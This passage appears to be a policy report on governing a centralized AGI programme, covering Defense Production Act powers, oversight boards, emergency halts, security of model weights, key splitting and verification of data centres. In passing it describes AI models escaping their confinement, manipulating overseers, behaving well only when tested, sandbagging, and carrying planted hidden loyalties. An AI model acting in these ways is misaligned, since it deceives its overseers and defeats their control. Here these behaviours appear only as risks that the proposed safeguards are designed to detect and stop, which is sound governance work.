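The government has already threatened to use the Act against an AI company. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept unrestricted military use of its model, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). If it refused, the Pentagon might invoke the Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the first threat in favour of a risk designation and a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products. Rozenshtein had already observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking the Act implied that the technology was essential, while a risk designation implied that its maker was a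 danger.

No court ruled on the Act's limits, so the law remains as uncertain as it was before the episode. Rozenshtein argues that this uncertainty may help the government, because a company facing criminal penalties may give in before a judge decides. But an agreement signed under threat would be a poor basis for a programme meant to last for years, because the company could still sue later and its staff might leave in the meantime.

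The Act is also temporary. Congress has reauthorised it at least 53 times since 1950, but it has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it in a stopgap law that the president signed on 2 September and that funds the government until 11 December. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the Act among the authorities covered. President Trump invoked the Act's financing powers for oil production on 22 October. Under H.R. 7688 most of the Act would last until 2031, but the president could use the priority powers only in a declared emergency or disaster. That limit is weaker than it looks, because a president can declare a national emergency himself.

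### Exclusivity through chip supply

A government could stop private companies from training frontier models without banning it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the US president might use the Defense Production Act to take so much computing power that nobody outside the programme could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

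In her legal argument, she quotes a power to "control the distribution of any supplies" in the marketplace, but those words come from a limit on a separate power over energy supplies. The better basis is the general power to allocate materials, services and facilities. To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the normal market. President Trump made such a finding for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020, in a single paragraph of an executive order.

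For AI, the president could make the same finding about advanced chips and order manufacturers to serve the programme first. If the programme ordered as many chips as they could make, other customers would receive no new ones. Large companies could still keep training for several years on the chips they already own. A run of 10^27 FLOP, Forethought's threshold, would take about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days at 40% of their nominal speed, which is about a sixth of the 1.8 million AI chips that Microsoft reportedly wanted by the end of 2024. To prevent such training, the president would also have to allocate the use of the companies' data centres. That would be a more aggressive use of a power that the government has hardly exercised since the Korean War.

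Exclusivity of this kind would be crude, because a shortage of chips would also affect hospitals, universities and companies that never intended to train a frontier model. A ban with a compute threshold would not apply to smaller models. Exclusivity based on chip orders could also end abruptly if the Act lapsed. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. Drafters who want exclusivity should therefore write it into a statute, with a compute threshold and a way to appeal, and use chip orders only to cover the months before Congress votes.

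### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected shocking advances in AI, perhaps together with the discovery that China had infiltrated American companies, to change opinion in Washington as quickly as Covid had in March 2020. Congress would then appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

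Aschenbrenner thought the programme would probably be a joint venture between the government, the cloud providers and the AI companies, which would "voluntarily" merge their work. He considered literal nationalisation possible but did not expect it. He also compared the relationship to defence contracting, in which Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but airliners to anyone. Private firms would develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the initial danger had passed, while military uses would stay with the government.

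He argued mainly that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that none should control something so powerful. He also feared that competition would push companies to rush through the most dangerous period. He was not confident that a government would do better, and complained that almost nobody had worked out how the project's organisation and chain of command would work. Pre-drafted designs are partly a response to that complaint.

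By late 2026 the companies had not merged and no such project existed, though his deadline had not yet passed. He was right that Washington would become much more involved. In 2026 the government threatened to compel Anthropic, ordered it to cut off foreign users of its best models, and discussed owning shares in AI companies. But these were separate decisions about particular companies and products, and had little in common with a plan for a single project.

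In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye describes a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They were sceptical of direct government management because private companies had the talent, but they saw a clear role for the state in protecting those companies from spies. Laye concludes that a second Manhattan Project is not feasible, though one workshop could not establish that. He would rather copy Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 vaccine programme. The government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and help with security, while companies did most of the development. This could meet Aschenbrenner's concern about theft, but a chief executive would still control the finished model.

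### The Genesis Mission

The US government compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, although the mission is much more modest. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed the order that launched it. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and says that project laid the basis for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. The Department of Energy (2025) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

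Under the order, the Secretary of Energy must build the American Science and Security Platform. This combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where AI can direct experiments. The order sets the Secretary a series of deadlines, counted from the day of signature:

- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors;
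- 90 days to identify the available computing resources, including those of industry partners;
- 120 days to choose the first data and models;
- 240 days to review the robotic laboratories;
- 270 days, or until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge.

The terms for companies are voluntary. The Secretary must prepare standard agreements for joint research and for sharing data and models. He must also set policies on who owns and may license inventions, how to protect trade secrets, and how to vet outside users. The order does not settle these questions and, like any executive order, provides no new money.

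The Genesis Mission's arrangement with companies is therefore close to an ordinary research partnership. Companies keep their weights, staff and products, and none has to stop training models. The mission is meant to provide shared compute and AI tools for science, and the order that created it never mentions AGI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits the laboratories' history better than the programme itself. Pham calls the mission a recognition of the race for AGI, but complains that it has no mechanism for bringing in private industry on a large scale. The complaint is mostly fair, although the standard agreements could become the first part of such a mechanism. They would also give a larger programme tested terms for security, intellectual property and access.

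### Public stakes or public ownership

In June 2026 US officials were considering whether the government should take stakes in AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). President Trump confirmed the discussions on 5 June and spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public. Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to households. Nobody had settled the size of the stakes. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that week that the government take 50% of the large AI companies, and Trump said his and Sanders's economic views were not "that far apart".

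Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes or profit-sharing). Thierer argues mainly that competition discovers which ideas work. Officials who co-owned AI systems, he argues, would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, and politics would influence their choices. He would deal with the risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

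In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He sees ownership as a question of sovereignty because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men. He points to researchers at these companies who think AI could kill everyone. He also criticises a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would step in only for harms above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

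By Ackerman's argument, the competition that Thierer defends is among a handful of companies that the public cannot inspect and that help write the general rules meant to restrain them. Thierer replies that regulation can address the danger without government ownership, and that state control of a technology used for communication threatens free speech. The February dispute lends some support to his warning. Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for mass surveillance because it was a private company, whereas the managers of a nationalised laboratory would have worked for the administration making the demand.

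Ackerman's legal plan is also weak. He would use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies, but the Act lost its requisition power in 1953, and the Constitution forbids taking the companies without payment. He acknowledges that France paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s.

Thierer is less convincing on small government stakes. A fund that held 5% of each large company, without votes, would not have to choose between their technical methods. It would instead create a conflict of interest, because a government that profits when AI companies grow has a reason to regulate them gently. A design could reduce this conflict by having the fund hold the same percentage of every large company and keeping it separate from the regulator. Sanders's 50% stake would be much harder to keep passive, since the government could control a company with the support of only a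 few other shareholders.

Neither writer explains who would restrain the government once it controlled a frontier model. Under regulation, private owners can still refuse officials' demands, though they may also refuse safety measures. Nationalisation removes their power to do either. A design for public ownership would therefore have to give somebody outside the president's chain of command the legal power to refuse an order.

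## Who can stop the work, and who holds the models

The legal power to refuse an order is not much use if its holder learns of a danger too late, or if the person giving the order can take the model anyway. A design therefore has to specify who can halt a training run or withhold a finished model, and who can access the weights. Both rules should be in force before the first large training run, because whoever controls a powerful model will have reasons to resist new limits.

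Hastings-Woodhouse focuses on the power to halt the work. She based her proposal on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should. Many of her ideas come from aviation, car manufacturing and nuclear power. Interviews were a sensible way to collect these ideas, but they cannot show how well the ideas would work in a laboratory that trains frontier models.

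### Following one alarm

Hastings-Woodhouse would let even a junior technician halt a training run at once if she saw the model trying to break out of the software environment that confines it. She could also halt the run if the model seemed to be pursuing undesirable goals, was becoming persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers, or had crossed a danger threshold that the programme set in advance. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

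The technician needs help from only one other person, the duty officer, who carries out the halt when she calls. Senior staff take turns as duty officer. The officer has no contact with the model while on duty, because its output might persuade the officer not to act.

The technician then has to justify what she did. In the example Hastings-Woodhouse gives, a report goes to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear of it within several more hours. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the people who must agree to it. If nobody lower down can resolve the concern, the board decides whether to resume. Before the board decides, the technical teams must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated step is acceptably safe.

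The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis over the programme. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes disconnecting the data centres from outside networks for security. This rules out a remote off switch, so the president's order would go to the same duty officer.

One person could therefore block both routes. An officer who was ill, unreachable or working for a foreign intelligence service might delay a halt when minutes mattered. It would be safer to have two officers on duty, either of whom could stop the run alone. The technician should also have her own switch in case neither answers.

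Most warnings would come through standard reports to the leadership. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed a capability on a set list, and each time "effective compute" had grown by a set amount. This measure counts better methods as well as more computing power. Company policies in 2025 offered precedents. OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Staff would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause.

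For urgent reports, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a US government system that has carried warnings of national security threats to the president since 1959. In its first year it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes, and an AI programme could run similar drills.

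### Four checkpoints

An alarm depends on somebody noticing a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse would also make the programme stop at set points in the development of each model, whether or not anyone was worried:

- before pre-training, once the plans for the run are final;
- after pre-training, before the further training that adapts the model to particular tasks and adds safety features;
- before internal deployment, when staff would start using the model for research or other work;
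- before any expansion of the model's permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case that included an emergency plan, and the board would have to approve the next step by a supermajority. If the board had five members and the rule was two thirds, four would have to agree, so any two could block the next step. The people who wanted to continue would have to show that the next step was safe. If they could not, they would have to stop, even if nobody could show that it was dangerous.

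Internal deployment needs its own checkpoint because a model can do serious harm before it is released to the public. Staff could misuse it, or it could speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI systems doing research made development 30 times as fast, overseers might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. She would set a hard limit on the speed-up and have the board approve firm limits on AI systems' authority.

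These rules have gaps. The four checkpoints cover use inside the programme but not release to outsiders. The board could also change the reporting requirements by a simple majority, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for low-risk, reversible decisions. Three of the five members could then raise the reporting thresholds until few warnings reached the board, which would weaken the supermajority rule without amending it. It would be better to require a supermajority to relax a reporting rule and a simple majority to tighten one.

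Even so, her proposal is far more complete than Forethought's draft treaty, which names nobody who can halt a training run. The draft says only that development will follow a "responsible scaling policy", which the members would agree later by supermajority. It does not say what rules apply until they do.

### Auditors, risk estimates and dissent

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the board would rely on two teams for much of its information. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. A risk team would estimate at each checkpoint how likely the next step was to cause a catastrophe, and would also forecast the risk several steps ahead.

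Hastings-Woodhouse takes the reason for the division from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Estimating a risk means describing it as accurately as possible, while deciding whether to accept it involves value judgements. People who want a particular decision may adjust the estimate to suit it. The Council did not recommend separate staff, because separate teams might communicate too little. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend them, because she expects rivalry between states to distort the estimates, and she suggests weekly joint meetings so that the teams share information.

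The estimates would be rough, since no established method exists for forecasting AI catastrophes and experts disagree widely. They could still help if the team made them the same way each time. The board might not trust an estimate of 2%, but it would learn something if the estimate at the previous checkpoint had been 0.5%.

A researcher who thinks the whole safety plan is mistaken may have no single event to report. For such cases, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel modelled on the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of civil nuclear power. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the researcher's chain of command, examines and decides on the objection. The researcher can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and can appeal the decision. This process has to resolve the objection, whereas some government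 dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear it.

She suggests that the internal auditors could sit on these panels. They would have a conflict of interest whenever a complaint concerned something they had approved or missed, so the programme should keep a list of outside experts with security clearances for those cases.

Researchers who report dangers would also need legal protection, including those who work for contractors. Current US law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An AI researcher may be unable to show that a danger is specific, because even specialists disagree about when and how a model might cause a disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

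### Three models for the board

Hastings-Woodhouse compares her board with three American bodies that dealt with nuclear technology:

| Body | Task | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee (1945) | Advise the president on nuclear energy, beginning with the use of the bomb against Japan | A civilian-led committee; four physicists advised it but were not full members | Advice only |
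| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Oversee the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities | Up to five experts in nuclear safety, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms; no more than three from one party | The department must give access and respond to recommendations, but can reject them |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Regulate civil reactors and nuclear materials | Five commissioners, appointed in much the same way; the law sets no particular level of expertise | Binding rules and licences |

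Her board would combine the expertise of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board with the binding powers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress would create it by statute, and it would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors on site. It would decide only technical safety questions, such as whether to train a larger model or use one for certain kinds of research. It could stop the programme, but elected leaders and diplomats would decide how to deal with rivals during the pause.

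The Interim Committee shows why she wants the experts to be full members. Many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the advice its panel of four physicists gave on using the bomb, and some set out their objections in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. The government did not have to follow the panel or the dissenters.

Combining these powers would be a bigger step than the comparison suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can give binding orders, but mainly to companies that own reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the government's own weapons sites, but Congress gave it no power to overrule the department that runs them. The new board would give binding orders to a programme that the government owned and considered vital to national security, something neither body does.

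*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are steering AI policy off course. This criticism matters less for a board's legal powers, which Congress could copy for any technology, than for the standard of proof, because AI researchers have no equivalent to nuclear engineers' estimates of how often a reactor will fail.

The US government's newest AI body is much weaker than any such board. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the force has no statutory authority. Its influence therefore depends on the president, so it could hardly restrain a programme he wanted to continue.

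### Sabotage by false alarm

Allowing junior employees to stop the programme would also allow a saboteur to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff could only request a halt and the compliance or risk team would have to respond quickly. She regards an immediate right to halt as more cautious, because a model might do irreversible harm within hours or even minutes. She calls that possibility speculative but thinks it would be hard to rule out in advance. Her main protection against abuse is to require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

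Short halts would cost little by the standards of such a programme. Leicht's budget for a public frontier model includes $275–300 billion for chips and data centres over four years, or about $8 million an hour. A one-hour false alarm every day would waste about 4% of the computing time. Engineers regularly save the state of a training run, so a halt should destroy little finished work. The saboteur would also have to give a reason for every halt, which would quickly attract attention.

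Planted evidence would be more dangerous. A foreign agency that could tamper with the tests might make a harmless model look deceptive. The evidence could survive the first hour's review, and under a two-thirds rule, two of the five board members could then keep the programme stopped if they believed it. Drafters cannot remove this risk without weakening the power to stop work, but they can require a second team to repeat the test on separate equipment and set a deadline for the board to examine the results. The second test would also help if frequent false alarms had made reviewers too quick to dismiss a real one.

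### Capture of the board

The opposite danger is a board that approves everything. A president could appoint members who already agree with the programme's leaders. Senate confirmation, a limit on members from one party, and a legal requirement for expertise would help a little.

Expertise in AI risk is harder to define than expertise in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Many people who know the subject might already work for the programme. She suggests looking for experts at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and among people who test defence technology.

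A president could also dismiss members who voted against his or her wishes. Donald Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed the legal protection against such dismissals. Empty seats would make capture easier. If two of the five seats were vacant and the rule counted only sitting members, two people would be enough for a two-thirds majority. The statute should therefore count the supermajority against all five seats, so that a president can't reduce the number of votes needed by leaving seats empty.

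Even independent members can be ineffective if the programme's leaders control what they hear. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025) of the company Gladstone AI investigate how a US superintelligence project could work. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the function of OpenAI's board was "to pretend to oversee the company", although some current employees disagreed. Officials and researchers also complained that some companies' policy teams filtered what the government learned. Harris and Harris recommend that overseers talk directly and constantly to the technical staff.

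Exaggerated reports about rivals could pressure even an honest board. Its members would find it hard to vote for a pause if officials told them China was six months from AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a separate division track rivals, because the people building AGI might overstate the competition to justify working faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious.

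### Safety cases that nobody can write yet

More fundamentally, the board may be asking for something impossible. US rules require nuclear reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set comparable limits for AI, but accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well, or deliberately underperform to hide what it can do. A complete understanding of its internal workings or a mathematical proof that it was safe would help, but researchers cannot supply either for frontier models.

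Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would probably cause long pauses and delay AGI until the science improved. That fits her priorities, but fits badly with the reasons a government would have for founding the programme. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead of China would be strongly tempted to lower the standard. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which she cites, allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. She argues that a single government project could hold to one standard because it would have no domestic competitors, but the project would still have foreign ones.

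Harris and Harris are more willing to continue under uncertainty. Most alignment researchers they spoke to put the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system between 10% and 80%, though they spoke to only 12 current or former researchers at leading companies. Harris and Harris still think control can be solved well enough for a national project. They would require the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to jointly approve major training decisions. This would be faster than going to an outside board, but all those leaders would have a stake in the project's success.

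A founding instrument should specify what happens if the technical teams cannot write a safety case. The board could approve narrow uses, such as supervised safety research, while refusing wider permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse already allows approval for particular purposes. If a long pause became necessary, she would have the United States tell China, ideally with evidence of the dangerous capability, and seek a treaty. This is one reason she wants a separate project on verification. The statute could require the government to open these talks after a fixed period, and before asking Congress for a lower standard.

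### Keeping the weights from thieves

The board's decisions would not bind anyone who had stolen the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for AI systems in a 2024 report for RAND. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives short definitions:

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
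| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Even SL5 does not guarantee complete protection. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a system, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A programme would have to defend against all of them, because a thief needs only one to work.

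Harris and Harris think a superintelligence project would almost certainly need SL5. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces and intelligence personnel and researchers at leading AI companies. In November 2024 they also toured a large data centre with a team of former special operators. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that no existing site came close to SL5. One security expert estimated that even SL4 would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment. He thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres.

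The visit also showed how exposed the sites were to physical attack. The team thought that an attack costing $20,000–30,000 could close a $2 billion facility for at least six months, although a cheap fix would prevent it. The RAND levels cover only theft, but Harris and Harris point out that destruction can lead to theft. If a programme lost its most secure data centre during a race, it would have to stop work or move its models somewhere less safe. They also worry that China, which makes many of the components in American data centres, could tamper with those parts.

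Outsiders cannot check the most alarming of these claims, because nearly all the interviewees are anonymous and the published text hides many details. Harris and Harris also want the United States to take a lead over China, so they have a reason to stress the threat. Their point about construction is easier to accept, because some defences against eavesdropping on a computer's electrical signals need shielding and extra distance between the servers and the walls, which are hard to add later.

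This is a problem for any programme that wants to start quickly. The rented computers and public supercomputers in Leicht's plan would probably not reach SL4, let alone SL5. The programme could use them for small experiments and early models. Its design should set a security level that a site must reach before training a model above a given size, and should let the board check at the first checkpoint whether the site has reached it.

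Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level of security for model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) refers to existing US government standards for rooms that hold secret material and for shielding equipment. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's outputs for stolen weights hidden inside them, with the aim of increasing the time needed for a secret theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Basic precautions also matter, since some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to the talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI.

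### Splitting the key

Members of an international programme would also have to worry about one another, especially the state that hosts the data centres. Forethought proposes encrypting and dividing the model weights so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

The founders would use threshold secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Because the weights of a frontier model fill a huge file, they would encrypt the file once and share out only the key, which is short enough to write on one line.

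Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random number, in this case 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each country receives one point on the line:

- Country A gets f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10;
- Country B gets f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2;
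- Country C gets f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

Any two countries can recover the key, which is the line's value at x = 0, because two points determine a straight line. From A to B, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so one step back from A's share gives 10 − 3 = 7. From B to C, the value also changes by 3, and two steps back from B's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. From A to C, the value changes by −5 over two steps, which equals 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so A and C also get 10 − 3 = 7.

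A single country learns nothing about the key. A knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. A key of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a key of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one line through A's point. Because the slope was random, all 11 remain equally likely.

For six of nine founders, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, modulo a very large prime number.

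Each founder holds one point. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely. 84 different groups of six founders could open the weights.

Under this scheme, the United States could not open the model weights alone, even with 52% of the votes, and any four founders could keep them closed. But six of the other eight founders could open them without the United States, which it would be unlikely to accept. The founders could solve this by splitting the key into two parts and requiring both. The United States would hold one part, and any five of the other eight could reconstruct the other. Opening the weights would then require the United States and five other founders, a rule much like the voting rule in Forethought's main proposal.

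If four founders lost their shares in the basic scheme, nobody could ever recover the key, so each founder needs a secure backup. Whoever creates the key could also secretly keep a copy. To prevent this, the treaty should require one of the existing cryptographic methods that let participants create their shares jointly without anyone ever seeing the whole key.

### When the host state takes the machines

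Encryption protects a model in storage, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Once six founders have provided their key shares to run the model, the decrypted weights are in the memory of machines in one country. That country's soldiers could enter the building, or its courts could order the operators to copy the weights. The other founders could then withhold their key shares, but the host would no longer need them. The weights are exposed for longer during training, because the chips work on them for months before the founders have a finished model to encrypt.

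Some chips decrypt data only inside a protected area. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for stronger hardware protection for model weights in places where current protected areas are not secure enough. Such hardware would be especially hard to secure against a host state, which could keep the chips for months and examine them in a laboratory, and might have legal power over the company that designed them.

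The kill switches that Forethought would give every founder are a second line of defence. A switch that cut the power would only delay the host, which could restore power and restart from a saved copy. A switch that erased the decrypted weights would be more effective, if the founders used it before the host made a copy. But a host planning a seizure would try to disable the switches first.

Remote switches also conflict with the disconnected data centres that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. Each founder could instead station an officer with a physical switch at every site, or the machines could stop automatically unless enough founders renewed their permission each day using codes delivered by courier. The host would then have to defeat the mechanism itself to keep the machines running, because blocking a signal would not be enough.

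In the basic scheme, any four of the nine founders could also make every encrypted copy permanently useless by destroying their shares and backups, which they could do from home. This would not affect weights the host had already decrypted, but it could stop the host from opening older models or backups.

If nine governments each hold an off switch, any one of them could disrupt the programme, and so could anyone who hacked a switch. The founders could copy the graduated pauses in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Any one founder could stop the machines for a day, while a longer halt would need four.

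Forethought's plan to put half the computing power outside the United States would reduce what the United States gained from a seizure, because the other founders would still have machines and perhaps a working copy of the model. But if eight countries shared that half equally, each would have only about 6% of the total, so they would have to keep working together to compete with the United States.

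Dispersal also makes the models harder to secure. Every additional copy is another target for thieves, and intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between distant sites would be too vulnerable even over dedicated fibre. They prefer remote sites in the American interior for protection against China. But the smaller founders would be safer from the United States if some of the machines were outside the country. A design cannot fully protect against both threats, so it should state which one it treats as more serious.

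Control of the weights also does not extend to what people know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's expertise, so a programme cannot isolate them as a single digital file. Even a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A host that seized the data centres could therefore also keep much of the knowledge needed to build the next model.

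These measures would make a seizure slower and less rewarding, but they could not prevent it. The smaller founders would also need something valuable they could threaten to withhold afterwards, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines. That threat would be weaker if the stolen model could help the host replace what it used to buy from them.

### Concentrated power inside the programme

A seizure might also come from within, because a single programme with the best model would give the people running it great power. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence for four years could have more power than any leader in history. Leaders usually need many people to carry out a large operation, and some of them may refuse, but one person with a capable enough AI system might be able to launch a devastating cyberattack without anyone else's approval.

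Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies would make such abuse less likely, because each government would fear domination by the others and demand checks. It also argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a coalition is less likely to want this than a single leader chosen at random. These arguments give good reason to expect safeguards in the founding treaty, but less assurance about what would happen once AGI existed, especially if one member could seize the machines.

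A monopoly would also remove outside competitors whose models might help detect or resist an abuse of power. But private control of AI has a similar danger, since a company's leaders could also misuse a powerful model. Harris and Harris heard this fear from researchers and investors in the industry.

Harris and Harris draw ideas from the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Base commanders and similar personnel have authority to launch in some circumstances, subject to further checks, so the president does not make every decision. An AI programme would likewise have to decide which actions a small group could take quickly and which needed approval from somebody accountable to voters. But a nuclear weapons operator has few choices, whereas a person can ask an AI system to do almost anything. Harris and Harris therefore want a way to check the instructions people give to the most dangerous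 models. They would also forbid anyone to use a highly persuasive model alone.

Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves this subject out of her report, but she proposes a plan in case people within the programme try to seize power. Responding might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The army would be a poor safeguard if the president, who commands it, were leading the attempt. The duty officer who carries out halts should therefore be legally required to obey the board even if the president objects.

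As another possible safeguard, Forethought wants the members to set limits on the model's constitution that would prevent loyalty to any one country or person. Auditors would still have to check that the finished model followed those limits, because someone with access to the training data could plant a hidden loyalty. The auditors would need access to both the data and the model.

A founding instrument could also divide control so that no one person or office held all four powers: to instruct the model, hold the key, order a halt and keep the record of the model's use. The record would be especially important after an abuse, because someone who had misused a model for an hour might leave no other evidence. An office outside the programme's chain of command should keep the record, and each founder should have a copy that the host state could not alter.

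## Checking what declared data centres are doing

A record that nobody can alter may still have been false from the start, so the members of a programme also need evidence from the machines, collected without relying on the operators' honesty. This is easiest at a declared site, a data centre that its owner has reported to the verifying body, because inspectors know where it is and can install equipment there.

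### What the members need to check

If a programme has exclusivity and several members, they will want to check three claims:

- no member is doing banned training outside the programme;
- the programme is keeping to its own limits, such as the approved size of a training run or a halt that the board has ordered;
- the programme trained its models to the agreed specification, and the models favour no member.

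A ban on outside training usually sets a limit in FLOP, because a verifier might be able to measure that. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states might ideally restrict dangerous work through international approval of a safety case. The science is too undeveloped for that, so the report uses a compute threshold as a stand-in.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the problem down. Owners first declare which large groups of chips they have and what they did with them. A verifier then has to confirm that:

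- the declared work happened as described;
- it complied with the rules;
- the same chips did no other large-scale work;
- the owner left no large group of chips off the list, which calls for a search rather than an inspection.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. Carefully testing every model it declares would achieve little if it could train another on the same chips undetected.

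In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because an international institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. They do not think states can yet verify rules about the computing in one another's data centres. If they are right, members should find it easier to check the programme than to check each other's data centres, as long as the members' staff work at the programme's sites and the host does not shut them out.

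Members would check for banned training outside the programme by combining a chip registry, inspections, and meters or other monitoring devices. They could use the same devices to check whether the programme had obeyed a halt, and training records to check whether a run had stayed within its approved size. To check compliance with the specification, they would need both training records and tests of the finished model.

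| Method | What the verifier collects | What it can show | What it exposes | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Serial numbers, owners and locations | The chips are where the owner says | The size and location of data centres | Deployable for new chips |
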